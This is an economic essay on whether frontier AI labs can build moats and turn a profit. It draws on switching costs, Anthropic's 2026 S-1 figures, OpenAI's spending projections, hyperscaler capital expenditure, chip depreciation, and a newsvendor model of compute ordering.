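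This supports Amodei's prediction that there will be few labs, but undermines the idea that they will be very profitable. Each firm's gross profit goes into its research budget, and its owners earn no more than they could have earned elsewhere. Amodei himself expects labs to "compete to push their research budgets up". Investors earn more only if something stops labs from raising these budgets, or if the market is big enough for, say, three labs to make money but too small for a fourth.

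Sutton's argument also assumes that a competitor has to pay for its own quality. AI labs get part of their quality free by copying published methods and distilling other labs' models, so even a very large research budget may not keep competitors out.

The size of a lab's training runs looks less important in light of evidence on where AI progress comes from. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An Nvidia B200 chip working at 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take about 31 million chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, that costs about $120 million,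 which hundreds of companies could afford.

But a competitor that spent $120 million would not get a Claude model, because it would lack the algorithms. Labs find these by running many experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the cost of entry is therefore research. An algorithm is easier to copy than a data centre, though, even if it took billions of dollars of experiments to find.

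Anthropic cannot rely on capital to protect it from Google, which has more. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but warned that the lead "could be fleeting" because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. Google has also invested in Anthropic and contracted to supply it with at least $121 billion of computing power.

### What stops customers from leaving

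A lab whose model is no better than its rivals' can still charge more if switching is expensive. If switching would cost the buyer *s* per task, the earlier limit on the leader's price rises by that amount:

$$p_L \le p_F + (v_L - v_F) + s$$

Much of the cost of switching models comes only once, when engineers rewrite instructions, repeat tests and repair whatever the new model breaks. Suppose this work costs $500,000. A company that pays $1 million a year for its model would have to save half its bill to recover the cost within a year, while one that pays $10 million would need to save only 5%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that about 250 customers had each paid Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. As bills grow, a one-off switching cost protects the lab less, unless customers also build more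 of their work around its model.

According to Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier, counting those who had since left, were paying nine times as much in total. Quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so most of the growth probably came from existing customers. These customers were evidently satisfied, but they were not necessarily locked in, since a customer can spend nine times as much on Claude and still give OpenAI a large share of its budget. The retention figure can also hide departures, because one customer's increased spending can offset the loss of several others.

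Few of Anthropic's customers seem to have promised to stay. Sacra puts the company's contracted future revenue at $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than it earned in the third quarter alone. Accounting rules let companies leave some short or usage-based contracts out of this figure. But customers who pay by usage, and can use less, provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter.

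There is little public data on which customers switch to which models. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical model on OpenRouter lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks. OpenAI's Luna ranked third there by tokens in mid-August, soon after its price cut, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But Opus cost more than 20 times as much per token, so it may well have brought in more money. Sacra finds that many larger companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task.

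More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Customers are clearly willing to change models, but many are moving from one Claude model to the next, which is easier than moving to another lab because they already know how Claude behaves.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study what this kind of experience is worth to a lab. In their model, an established lab sells to a company that adapts its AI for end users, and a competing lab appears later. The more the company uses the first lab's model, the more cheaply it can adapt that lab's models in future. The first lab chooses its fee and how much technical information to publish, which helps customers adapt its model but can also help them adapt a competitor's. Its best strategy depends on how much the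 customer learns:

- **Weak learning:** the lab charges a high fee, publishes everything and accepts that the customer will leave when the competitor arrives.
- **Moderate learning:** it keeps the fee high but publishes less, to make leaving harder.
- **Strong learning:** it charges a low fee at first so that the customer uses the model heavily, and makes its money later from a customer who no longer wants to leave.

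So a lab can build a moat from its customers' experience with its AI, but it has to accept low margins while doing so. Xu and colleagues also find that customers are harder to keep when they can apply what they have learned to another lab's AI. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured how much of the experience carries over. The theoretical model also holds the quality of the labs' AI fixed, so it leaves out competitors releasing something better, which seems to be the main reason customers switch.

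Labs try to raise switching costs by connecting their models to a customer's files, software and procedures. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic still needs to become embedded in customers' work. It has made some progress. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and consulting firms build Claude into systems for their clients. But Anthropic connects Claude to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that competing models can also use. That made the connections spread quickly, but it also makes them easier for customers to reuse if they switch to another model.

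Selling finished applications instead of model access would make users less likely to leave, but it puts a lab in competition with its own customers. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on open weights from Moonshot AI. Both companies kept their users when they changed models.

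Distribution matters most for consumers, who tend to use whatever is already in front of them. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and Google can put Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome. But few consumers pay. Anthropic earned $17 billion in a quarter with far less reach, and wide distribution seems neither necessary nor sufficient for winning business customers. Google's distribution could also give it a reason to sell AI cheaply, since a good assistant protects its search business.

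Evans acknowledged that learning from users might create a network effect. If that effect were strong, OpenAI should have pulled ahead long ago. Instead, Axios judged that Anthropic, with far fewer users, had taken the lead by June 2026. The most useful data may also belong to a lab's customers. In the model by Xu and colleagues, the customer gains the experience. A company like Cursor can use what it learns from programmers to improve its own model. Many businesses do not want a lab to keep their data, so some American hosts promise to store nothing when they run Moonshot's Kimi K3.

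### AI that speeds up its own development

A lab could keep its lead if its models made its own research faster than its competitors'. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, describes this as the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. In an amended version of the filing, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

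The value of such acceleration depends on who else has it. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower. If only the leader's research doubles in speed, then after a year the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace while the follower has made 12, so the lead has grown to 16 months. If both double their speed, the follower covers the original four-month gap in two months. The leader's technical advantage is as large as before, but the leader has half as long to earn money from it, while its chips and loans last as long as before.

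Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models (AP, 2026). But other labs have sped up too. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineers about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and later about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that Anthropic is ahead. The case in which both labs speed up currently looks closer to the truth.

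Secrecy might protect an AI company's margins. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things that its competitors don't know and could use. METR also describes considerable uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence, including among Anthropic's researchers.

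A lab could keep its best model for its own research, but it would lose sales. If it sells the model, competitors' engineers may be able to use it too. More computing power helps in either case, because AI researchers need chips to run their experiments. So if AI-led research becomes a moat, it may favour the labs with the most chips over the one that automated its research first.

An agreement between labs to slow down could also change who keeps a lead. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. While the leaders waited at a limit, followers would catch up. But the leaders would save part of what they now spend on outdoing one another, and in Sutton's theory that spending uses up their profits.

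### Did Anthropic's customers stay loyal?

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026 while many users were unhappy with its models, which makes that quarter a rough test of their loyalty. These are its revenues, with the figure for late 2025 calculated from Sacra's totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
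| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, about as fast as at the end of 2025. Growth in the two quarters in between was unusually fast, and no company can more than double its revenue every three months for long. But the slowdown was not just the effect of a larger base, because the dollar increase in quarterly revenue also fell, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

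Mowshowitz blames the models. He says users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, customers had trouble with data retention on Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Astra appeared only on 3 September, too late to explain most of the quarter, but OpenAI had announced its GPT-5.6 models just before the quarter began. If he is right, customers have little loyalty and sent new work elsewhere as soon as Claude fell behind.

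Price cuts explain only a little. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by about 52%.

Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, presumably because of summer holidays. A seasonal slowdown would not be evidence about customer loyalty, but the previous summer gives this explanation little support. Anthropic's revenue was $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the third quarter alone. For growth that summer to have been as low as 47%, revenue would have had to more than quadruple between the first and second quarters. Holidays would also affect every lab, whereas Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did badly compared with OpenAI and others.

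A shortage of chips is more plausible. A company that was losing customers would be unlikely to pay extra for $5 billion of short-term computing power, unless it wanted the power for research. Anthropic may have had to turn customers away before the new capacity arrived. But its spending on computing rose by about 78% from the second quarter to the third, much faster than its revenue. Some of the increase went on higher prices and some on research, so it is unclear how much more computing power Anthropic could offer its customers. The discounts are also inconclusive. A lab with no spare capacity has little reason to offer them, but Anthropic may have agreed to some of them long beforehand, and newer models can be cheaper to run.

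Weak models and scarce chips probably both contributed, and seasonality played a smaller part. Even so, revenue grew by almost half in a quarter when users complained about the product and rivals cut their prices. Most existing customers must have stayed, at least for the work they had already set up. Anthropic seems to have had much less influence over where they sent new work, which soon exceeds existing work in a market growing this fast.

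Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, after the release of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October, 23% more than in July. That does not yet point to a rebound. Even a rebound would not prove that customers are loyal, since buyers who come back for a better model can leave again when a competitor releases one.

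## Does revenue cover the cost of building and running models?

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered about 96% of its operating expenses, including research on future models. OpenAI is further from breaking even and expects that between 2026 and 2030 it will spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in. Both labs rent most of their computing power, so other companies paid for most of the equipment and will not know for years whether they have recovered the cost.

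### How a lab can lose money on profitable models

In Amodei's hypothetical example, a lab spends $1 billion training a model and the next year earns $3 billion from it after the cost of serving customers. The model makes a $2 billion profit over its life, but the lab loses $7 billion that year because it also spends $10 billion training the next model.

The table continues the example. Each model brings in four times what it cost to train, and training budgets stop growing in the fourth year.

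| Year | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Training the next model | Lab's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | −$7 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | −$70 billion |
| 4 | $400 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | +$200 billion |

Every model here is profitable, yet the lab loses $78 billion over three years before making a $200 billion profit in the fourth. Investors have to cover the $70 billion loss in year three before the model they are funding has any customers. If competition then halves that model's price and usage does not rise in response, fourth-year revenue falls to $200 billion and the profit disappears.

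With these proportions, each dollar spent training last year's model brings in $3 this year after serving costs. The lab loses money if the next model costs more than three times as much to train as the last one. Amodei told Patel that the industry's computing power was growing about threefold a year. If training budgets grew at that rate, a lab with the margins in his example would break even.

### Is training a temporary cost?

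An AI lab probably couldn't stop training new models and keep its customers for long, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That would make training different from a retail chain's spending on new shops, because a chain that loses money by expanding can stop and live on the profits from its existing shops.

Amodei does not expect training to stop either. In the mature lab he described to Patel, half of a $100 billion yearly computing budget still goes on training. The other half serves customers who pay $150 billion, so the lab makes $50 billion. More generally, suppose a lab spends *C* on computing power, uses a share *s* of it to serve customers, and earns a gross margin *g* on those sales. Before salaries and other costs, its profit is:

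$$C\left(\frac{s}{1-g}-1\right)$$

Revenue covers the cost of building and running models when a lab's gross margin is larger than the share of its computing power that goes to research. In Amodei's example of a mature lab, the gross margin is 67% and research uses 50% of the computing power, so revenue would cover the cost.

Amodei and Patel therefore agree that labs will always have to keep training models, but disagree about how much training a lab needs. Patel argued that if AI progress is as valuable as Amodei believes, a lab should put more than half of its computing power into training and forgo the profit. Amodei replied that training has diminishing returns. Raising a $50 billion training budget to $70 billion makes it only 1.4 times as large, and the lab might gain more by spending the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers.

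That reply is less convincing when competitors are spending too. The premium a lab can charge depends on the gap between its model and the next best one, so a small improvement can be worth a lot if it determines which lab is ahead. Training spending that only keeps a lab level with its rivals is a running cost and the rest is investment in growth, but no lab's accounts separate the two.

A single year's profit is also a poor guide, as Amodei pointed out, because a lab orders its computing power before it knows how much customers will want. In his example, the lab buys $100 billion of computing power. If customers need only $30 billion of it, revenue is $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion, but its researchers can use the other $70 billion of computing power. If customers need $70 billion, revenue is $210 billion and the lab makes $110 billion, but its researchers have only $30 billion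 of computing power left, which may make the next model worse.

### What Anthropic earned and spent

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, became public on 26 October with results for the first half of the year. The *S-1/A-1*, an amendment a week later, added third-quarter results. In the table, the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The third-quarter computing cost is an estimate based on a rise of about 78% over the second quarter.

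| 2026 | Revenue | All computing costs | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 | −$0.6 billion |

Press reports of these accounts contain figures that seem to conflict. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) says that Anthropic makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing. It also gives a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half, but revenue in that period was $16.3 billion, almost seven times as much.

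The two figures differ because they count different costs over different periods. Cost of revenue includes only the cost of serving customers. The two-dollar figure divides revenue by all computing costs, including research, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows that it covers only the second quarter. For the whole first half, compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), which works out to $1.82 of revenue per dollar of expense. The ratio was probably below two dollars in the third quarter as well.

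Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half. That is more than the $8.9 billion it spent on computing for all purposes, so the $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including salaries. Total operating expenses of about $17.0 billion are consistent with this, since subtracting $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research leaves $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else.

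On these figures, Anthropic's gross margin was about 85%. If all of the cost of revenue was for computing, about 73% of its computing costs went on research and other uses. By Amodei's test, Anthropic covered its computing costs, with $7.3 billion left over. Salaries and other expenses came to $8.0 billion, leaving an operating loss of $0.7 billion.

The gross margin was only about 12% a year earlier. It rose because revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers grew by 135%. Such a large change calls for some caution, because the same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, and a company has to decide how to divide their cost. Comparing revenue with all computing costs avoids this problem and also shows a large improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, finds that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in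 the second quarter of 2026. Parekh also expects OpenAI to set its prices with these newly public margins in mind.

The accounts partly support both views of training. Anthropic's computing bill for the last quarter of 2025 was about $2.9 billion, judging by Tully's ratio, and two quarters later its revenue was $11.6 billion. Research can look cheaper when compared with the later revenue of the models it produced, but only while sales grow quickly. Without its research budget, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, but it would soon have had only old models to sell.

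### Why Anthropic slipped back into a loss

Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. Rijo quotes the company as attributing the increase to $5.0 billion of short-term computing power and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Anthropic did not say how much more the short-term capacity cost than capacity under its long contracts, but a 13% premium would account for all of the $567 million loss.

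Anthropic also reports an adjusted result, which leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives to staff. By that measure it stayed profitable, but according to Nolan the margin fell from 19% to 15%. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it is still a cost to the other shareholders because it shrinks their part of the company. Even on the adjusted figures, a price war that cut prices by 15% would wipe out the profit unless customers bought more.

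The net losses were far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of this came from convertible notes, which are loans the company can repay in shares. If a note entitles its holder to shares worth $10 million and the company's value doubles, the company owes shares worth $20 million. If it carries the note at its current value, it records a $10 million loss without paying anyone. Changes in the value of such notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the first-half loss, and Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion of expense to related agreements.

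Those losses arose because investors valued Anthropic more highly. They are real for earlier shareholders, who will own less of the company after the notes become shares, but they don't measure whether customers pay enough for Claude.

Anthropic's finances look better in cash terms than in either result. Tully reports that its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half, while its capital expenditure was only $482 million. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and concludes that it has spent very little money. It has spent little so far because cloud companies bought the chips and Anthropic paid to use them, so the capital expenditure appeared in the cloud companies' accounts. Tully reports that Anthropic now plans to buy some of the equipment itself for data centres that others operate. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data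 centre's cost, so Anthropic's own capital expenditure will probably grow quickly. It has also promised to buy far more computing power than it uses today.

### What OpenAI expects to spend

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. The best figures come from a presentation it prepared for a computing deal in July 2026, which the Financial Times obtained. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares it with OpenAI's earlier projections:

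| OpenAI's projections | Earlier in 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | – | about $36 billion |
| Revenue in 2030 | – | $350 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure to 2030 | about $600 billion (February) | about $856 billion |
| Cash shortfall, 2026–2030 | about $305 billion (May) | $278 billion |

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, close to what OpenAI expected for the whole year. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 77% a year for four years to reach $350 billion in 2030. At that steady rate, its revenue from 2026 through 2030 would total about $760 billion, less than its planned spending on computing and infrastructure alone. Anthropic, by comparison, took in about $1.80 for each dollar of computing costs in those nine months of 2026.

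The comparison is partly unfair to OpenAI because some of its spending to 2030 would prepare for later sales. Stan also explains that the cash shortfall could shrink while the computing bill grew by more than 40% because OpenAI's partners are financing much of the construction. The February figure may also have covered a narrower range of costs. But if partners pay for a data centre and recover the money through rent, OpenAI will still pay for it later.

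OpenAI made these projections before its steepest price cuts of the summer and autumn. They may still prove right if cheaper models attract enough new use. But OpenAI plans to lose an average of $56 billion a year, so it depends on investors believing its forecasts until at least 2030.

### Why hyperscalers can carry larger losses

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of their older businesses. By Fitzgerald's count, they had $62 billion left after capital expenditure in the year to September 2026. They had spent over $515 billion on capital projects since January, so their operations must have generated well over $500 billion in cash that year. OpenAI's projected five-year shortfall is roughly what those operations generate in six months.

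But the cushion is shrinking quickly. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital expenditure at the same four companies and Oracle. The 2026 figures are forecasts made in June, mostly by the companies, and the 2027 figures are the paper's own estimates.

| Billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
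| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

If the 2027 estimates are right, the four largest companies will spend about $250 billion more that year than they now plan to spend in 2026. They have $62 billion to spare, so their operating cash flow would have to grow by about $190 billion in a year to cover the rest. Otherwise, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

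Alphabet's capital expenditure already exceeded its operating cash flow in the third quarter, at about $52 billion compared with about $43 billion. Oracle has much less financial slack. Its forecast capital expenditure for the fiscal year that ended in May 2026 was $65 billion, almost as much as its revenue of $67 billion, and it arranged a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026. Wachter and Wachter write that all five companies "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately". This seems much too strong for Alphabet, which could cut its spending and rely on advertising revenue, but it is a reasonable worry about Oracle.

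### How long do AI chips last?

Alphabet reported a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter that it ran short of cash. This can happen partly because of depreciation, since a company pays for chips at once but spreads their cost over their expected life when calculating profit. For $60 billion of chips, the yearly charge is $10 billion if they are expected to last six years, or $20 billion if they are expected to last three.

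Suppose those chips bring in $18 billion a year after running costs. With a six-year schedule, the owner reports a profit of $8 billion a year. With a three-year schedule, it reports a loss of $2 billion a year for the first three years, though the cash it receives is the same. If the chips do last six years, total reported profit over that time is $48 billion under either schedule. If they become worthless after three, the owner with the six-year schedule will have reported $24 billion of profit and must write off the remaining $30 billion at once.

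While spending grows this fast, the choice of depreciation schedule has a large effect on profits. If servers make up 65% of the five companies' forecast spending for 2026, depreciation on those servers alone would be about $82 billion a year over six years, or $164 billion a year over three.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by depreciating their computing equipment over too many years. He argued that Nvidia's chips are useful for only two or three years because better ones replace them so quickly, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In 2025 Amazon shortened the depreciation schedule for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own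 to five and a half.

A chip can become unprofitable to run while it still works. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rises by 49% a year. Once anyone can buy new chips freely, an old chip's rent therefore has to fall by about a third each year to stay competitive. At that rate, if a chip initially rents for $3 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, its rent falls below its running cost after about four and a half years.

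The case for longer chip lives rests on the shortage. Customers who cannot get new chips will pay for old ones, and many tasks don't need the newest hardware. In November 2026, rents outside the hyperscalers for Nvidia's A100 rose 4.4%, more than six years after the chip's launch. This is good evidence that AI chips can stay in use for six years, and it makes it hard to believe that all AI chips last only two or three.

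A one-month rise in the A100's rent doesn't show how far that rent had fallen since 2020, so it doesn't settle whether a six-year depreciation schedule is accurate. Chips bought in 2026 will also be competing in 2031 with the capacity that companies are now rushing to build. And equal yearly charges make sense only if a chip earns about the same every year. If rents fall by a third a year, a chip collects 77% of its six years of rent in the first three, while the owner charges only half of its cost to those years. Early profits would then look better than they are, even if six years is the right lifespan.

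### How much revenue would justify the spending?

The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's table spent about $150 billion a year before the boom. Their spending above that level totals roughly $910 billion for 2024 to 2026. To earn a 10% return on that money over five years, as in the earlier payback example, they would need about $240 billion a year after running costs. If they keep 60 cents of each dollar of sales after those costs, they would need $400 billion a year in extra sales. The more of the money that went into buildings, which outlast chips, the less they would need. Some of the return will also come from better advertising and other existing products, not from AI customers. Even so, Newton estimated that labs and software companies were paying only about $55 billion a year for computing power in mid-2026.

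Wachter and Wachter approach the problem from the other end. They assume that the companies know their business and keep investing until the last dollar only just pays for itself, and then ask what the companies must believe. In their model, output depends on productivity *z* and capital *K*:

$$Y = z^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

Here *α* is capital's share of output. Adding more data centres to the same technology brings in less and less, so a company stops when the next dollar of capital earns just enough to cover the return investors require, *r*, and the rate at which equipment loses its value, *δ*. If no further jump in productivity is in prospect, this gives:

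$$\alpha\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{1-\alpha} = r+\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad K = z\left(\frac{\alpha}{r+\delta}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The best amount of capital is therefore proportional to productivity, so a company that wants 2.7 times as much capital must think its technology has become 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter infer roughly this increase from spending up to 2027. It is much smaller than the sevenfold growth in yearly spending because the companies already owned a lot of equipment. For example, if equipment loses 15% of its value each year and spending before the boom just replaced what was lost, the spending in the table makes the total stock about 2.6 times as large by the end of 2027.

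A productivity jump of that size would add about five percentage points to economic growth between 2026 and 2030, and AI would make up 8% of the economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7% over ten years. Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance per year over a two-year window. In the most extreme scenario, additional growth reaches 58 percentage points and AI makes up 39% of the economy.

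These are estimates of what companies believe, and the companies could be wrong. The method also treats the AI sector as a single investor that keeps what its capital earns. If rival labs and cloud companies compete away the gains, customers would get most of the benefit even if the technology became 2.7 times as productive. The paper's reasoning fails too if companies are investing mainly out of fear. Google might build a data centre it expects to lose money on if it thought falling behind in AI would cost it more in lost search advertising. Its spending would then reflect the advertising revenue it wants to protect, and would be weak evidence that AI itself will be profitable.

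## Why commit to computing power before demand is known?

A data centre takes one or two years to build, so a lab has to order computing power long before it knows how much its customers will want. If it orders too little, it turns customers away or pays a premium for short-term capacity. If it orders too much, it pays for machines that earn nothing. By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing power, when its yearly revenue was less than a tenth of that.

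### How a growing lab could bankrupt itself

In the February interview, Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power, given how soon Amodei expected very powerful AI. Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at around $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, annual revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready for that growth, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of computing power a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all.

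If revenue then reached only $800 billion a year, Amodei said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save the company. It would be $200 billion short every year before paying salaries. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, leaving a gap of $750 billion. If the growth came a year late, Anthropic's revenue would be $100 billion a year when the bills of $1 trillion a year started.

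The example is extreme because the order would use up all the revenue even if the forecast were right. A lab that earns $2 in revenue for every $1 of computing power would need to buy only $500 billion of computing power to earn $1 trillion, and could still pay for it if revenue were $800 billion. Amodei made a similar point when he called Anthropic's margins "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little".

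Amodei said a lab's profits are hard to predict because of a "cone of uncertainty", a range of possible outcomes that widens the further ahead a company looks. Anthropic's growth in 2026 gives an idea of how wide that range can be. The table starts from Sacra's estimate that revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October.

| Growth after October 2026 | Yearly rate of revenue at the end of 2027 |
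|---|---|
| 23% a quarter, as between July and October | $210 billion |
| 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter | $480 billion |
| Tenfold a year, as in Amodei's example | $1.2 trillion |

Anthropic has to place its orders for late 2027 while all three outcomes are still possible.

### How much capacity is worth ordering?

Operations research, the mathematical study of business decisions, has a standard rule for this problem. It takes its name from a newsvendor who buys papers each morning without knowing how many people will want one, and cannot return the leftovers. Suppose a unit of capacity costs *c* and earns *p* if a customer uses it. The seller pays *c* for an extra unit in any case, but earns *p* only if demand exceeds the capacity it has already ordered. If *F*(*Q*) is the chance that demand falls short of capacity *Q*, the seller should keep ordering until:

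$$p\,(1-F(Q)) = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(Q)=\frac{p-c}{p}$$

The fraction on the right is the gross margin. A lab with a gross margin of 67% should therefore order enough computing power to have a 67% chance of ending up with spare capacity.

In the next table, a unit of computing power costs $1, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 billion and 500 billion units. The last column shows the largest order the lab could pay for out of revenue in a bad year, when demand is 140 billion units. Demand has a one-in-ten chance of being lower than that.

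| Price per unit | Chance of spare capacity | Best order | Average profit | Largest affordable order in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 67% | 367 billion units | $467 billion | 420 billion units |
| $2.00 | 50% | 300 billion units | $200 billion | 280 billion units |
| $1.25 | 20% | 180 billion units | $35 billion | 175 billion units |

A lab with thinner margins should commit to less computing power, so a moat affects how much a lab can sensibly order as well as what it earns on each unit. A lab that orders for one margin and then earns a smaller one can lose money. Suppose it expects to charge $3 and orders 367 billion units, but competitors force the price down to $1.25. If the lower price attracts no extra demand, the lab loses $19 billion on average, and $242 billion if demand is at the bottom of the range.

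The newsvendor rule gives the highest average profit, which suits someone who can repeat the same bet many times. A lab might not survive its first bad year, so it has reason to order less. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. In the table, this precaution makes no difference to a lab that charges $3, because its revenue would cover the rule's order even in a bad year. At the two lower prices, the lab has to order slightly less than that.

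The rule is hard to apply to Anthropic because so much of its computing power goes to research. Its gross margin on serving customers was about 85% in the first half of 2026, which would justify an 85% chance of spare capacity. But in the third quarter it earned only $1.70 for each dollar it spent on all its computing, which would justify a 41% chance. The lower figure is more appropriate if a lab needs more research to keep more customers.

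A lab can also wait and buy short-term capacity if demand turns out to be high. If it has ordered too little, it then loses only the premium on that capacity, not the whole sale. If short-term capacity costs 50% more than capacity ordered in advance, the most profitable advance order leaves a 33% chance of spare capacity, whatever the lab charges its customers. Anthropic relied heavily on this option in the third quarter, when short-term contracts made up about half of its computing bill, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). It had evidently ordered too little in advance, as often happens when a company plans for low growth and growth is high. But a lab can buy short-term capacity only while someone has spare chips.

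### Why labs may order too much

A customer who cannot get enough computing power from one lab may leave it for good, which Amodei gave as the main danger of ordering too little. The lab would then lose future profit as well as the immediate sale. If a lab charges $2 per unit, and turning a customer away also costs it $1 of future profit, it does best to order enough to have a 67% chance of spare capacity. Without that future loss, the best chance would be 50%.

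That reasoning is sound for each lab, but the labs cannot all win the same customers. Suppose two labs each make $10 billion if both place modest orders. If only one places a large order, it takes customers from the other and makes $15 billion, while the other loses $5 billion. If both place large orders, spare capacity drives prices down and each loses $3 billion. A large order is the better choice for each lab whatever the other does, so both place one and lose money.

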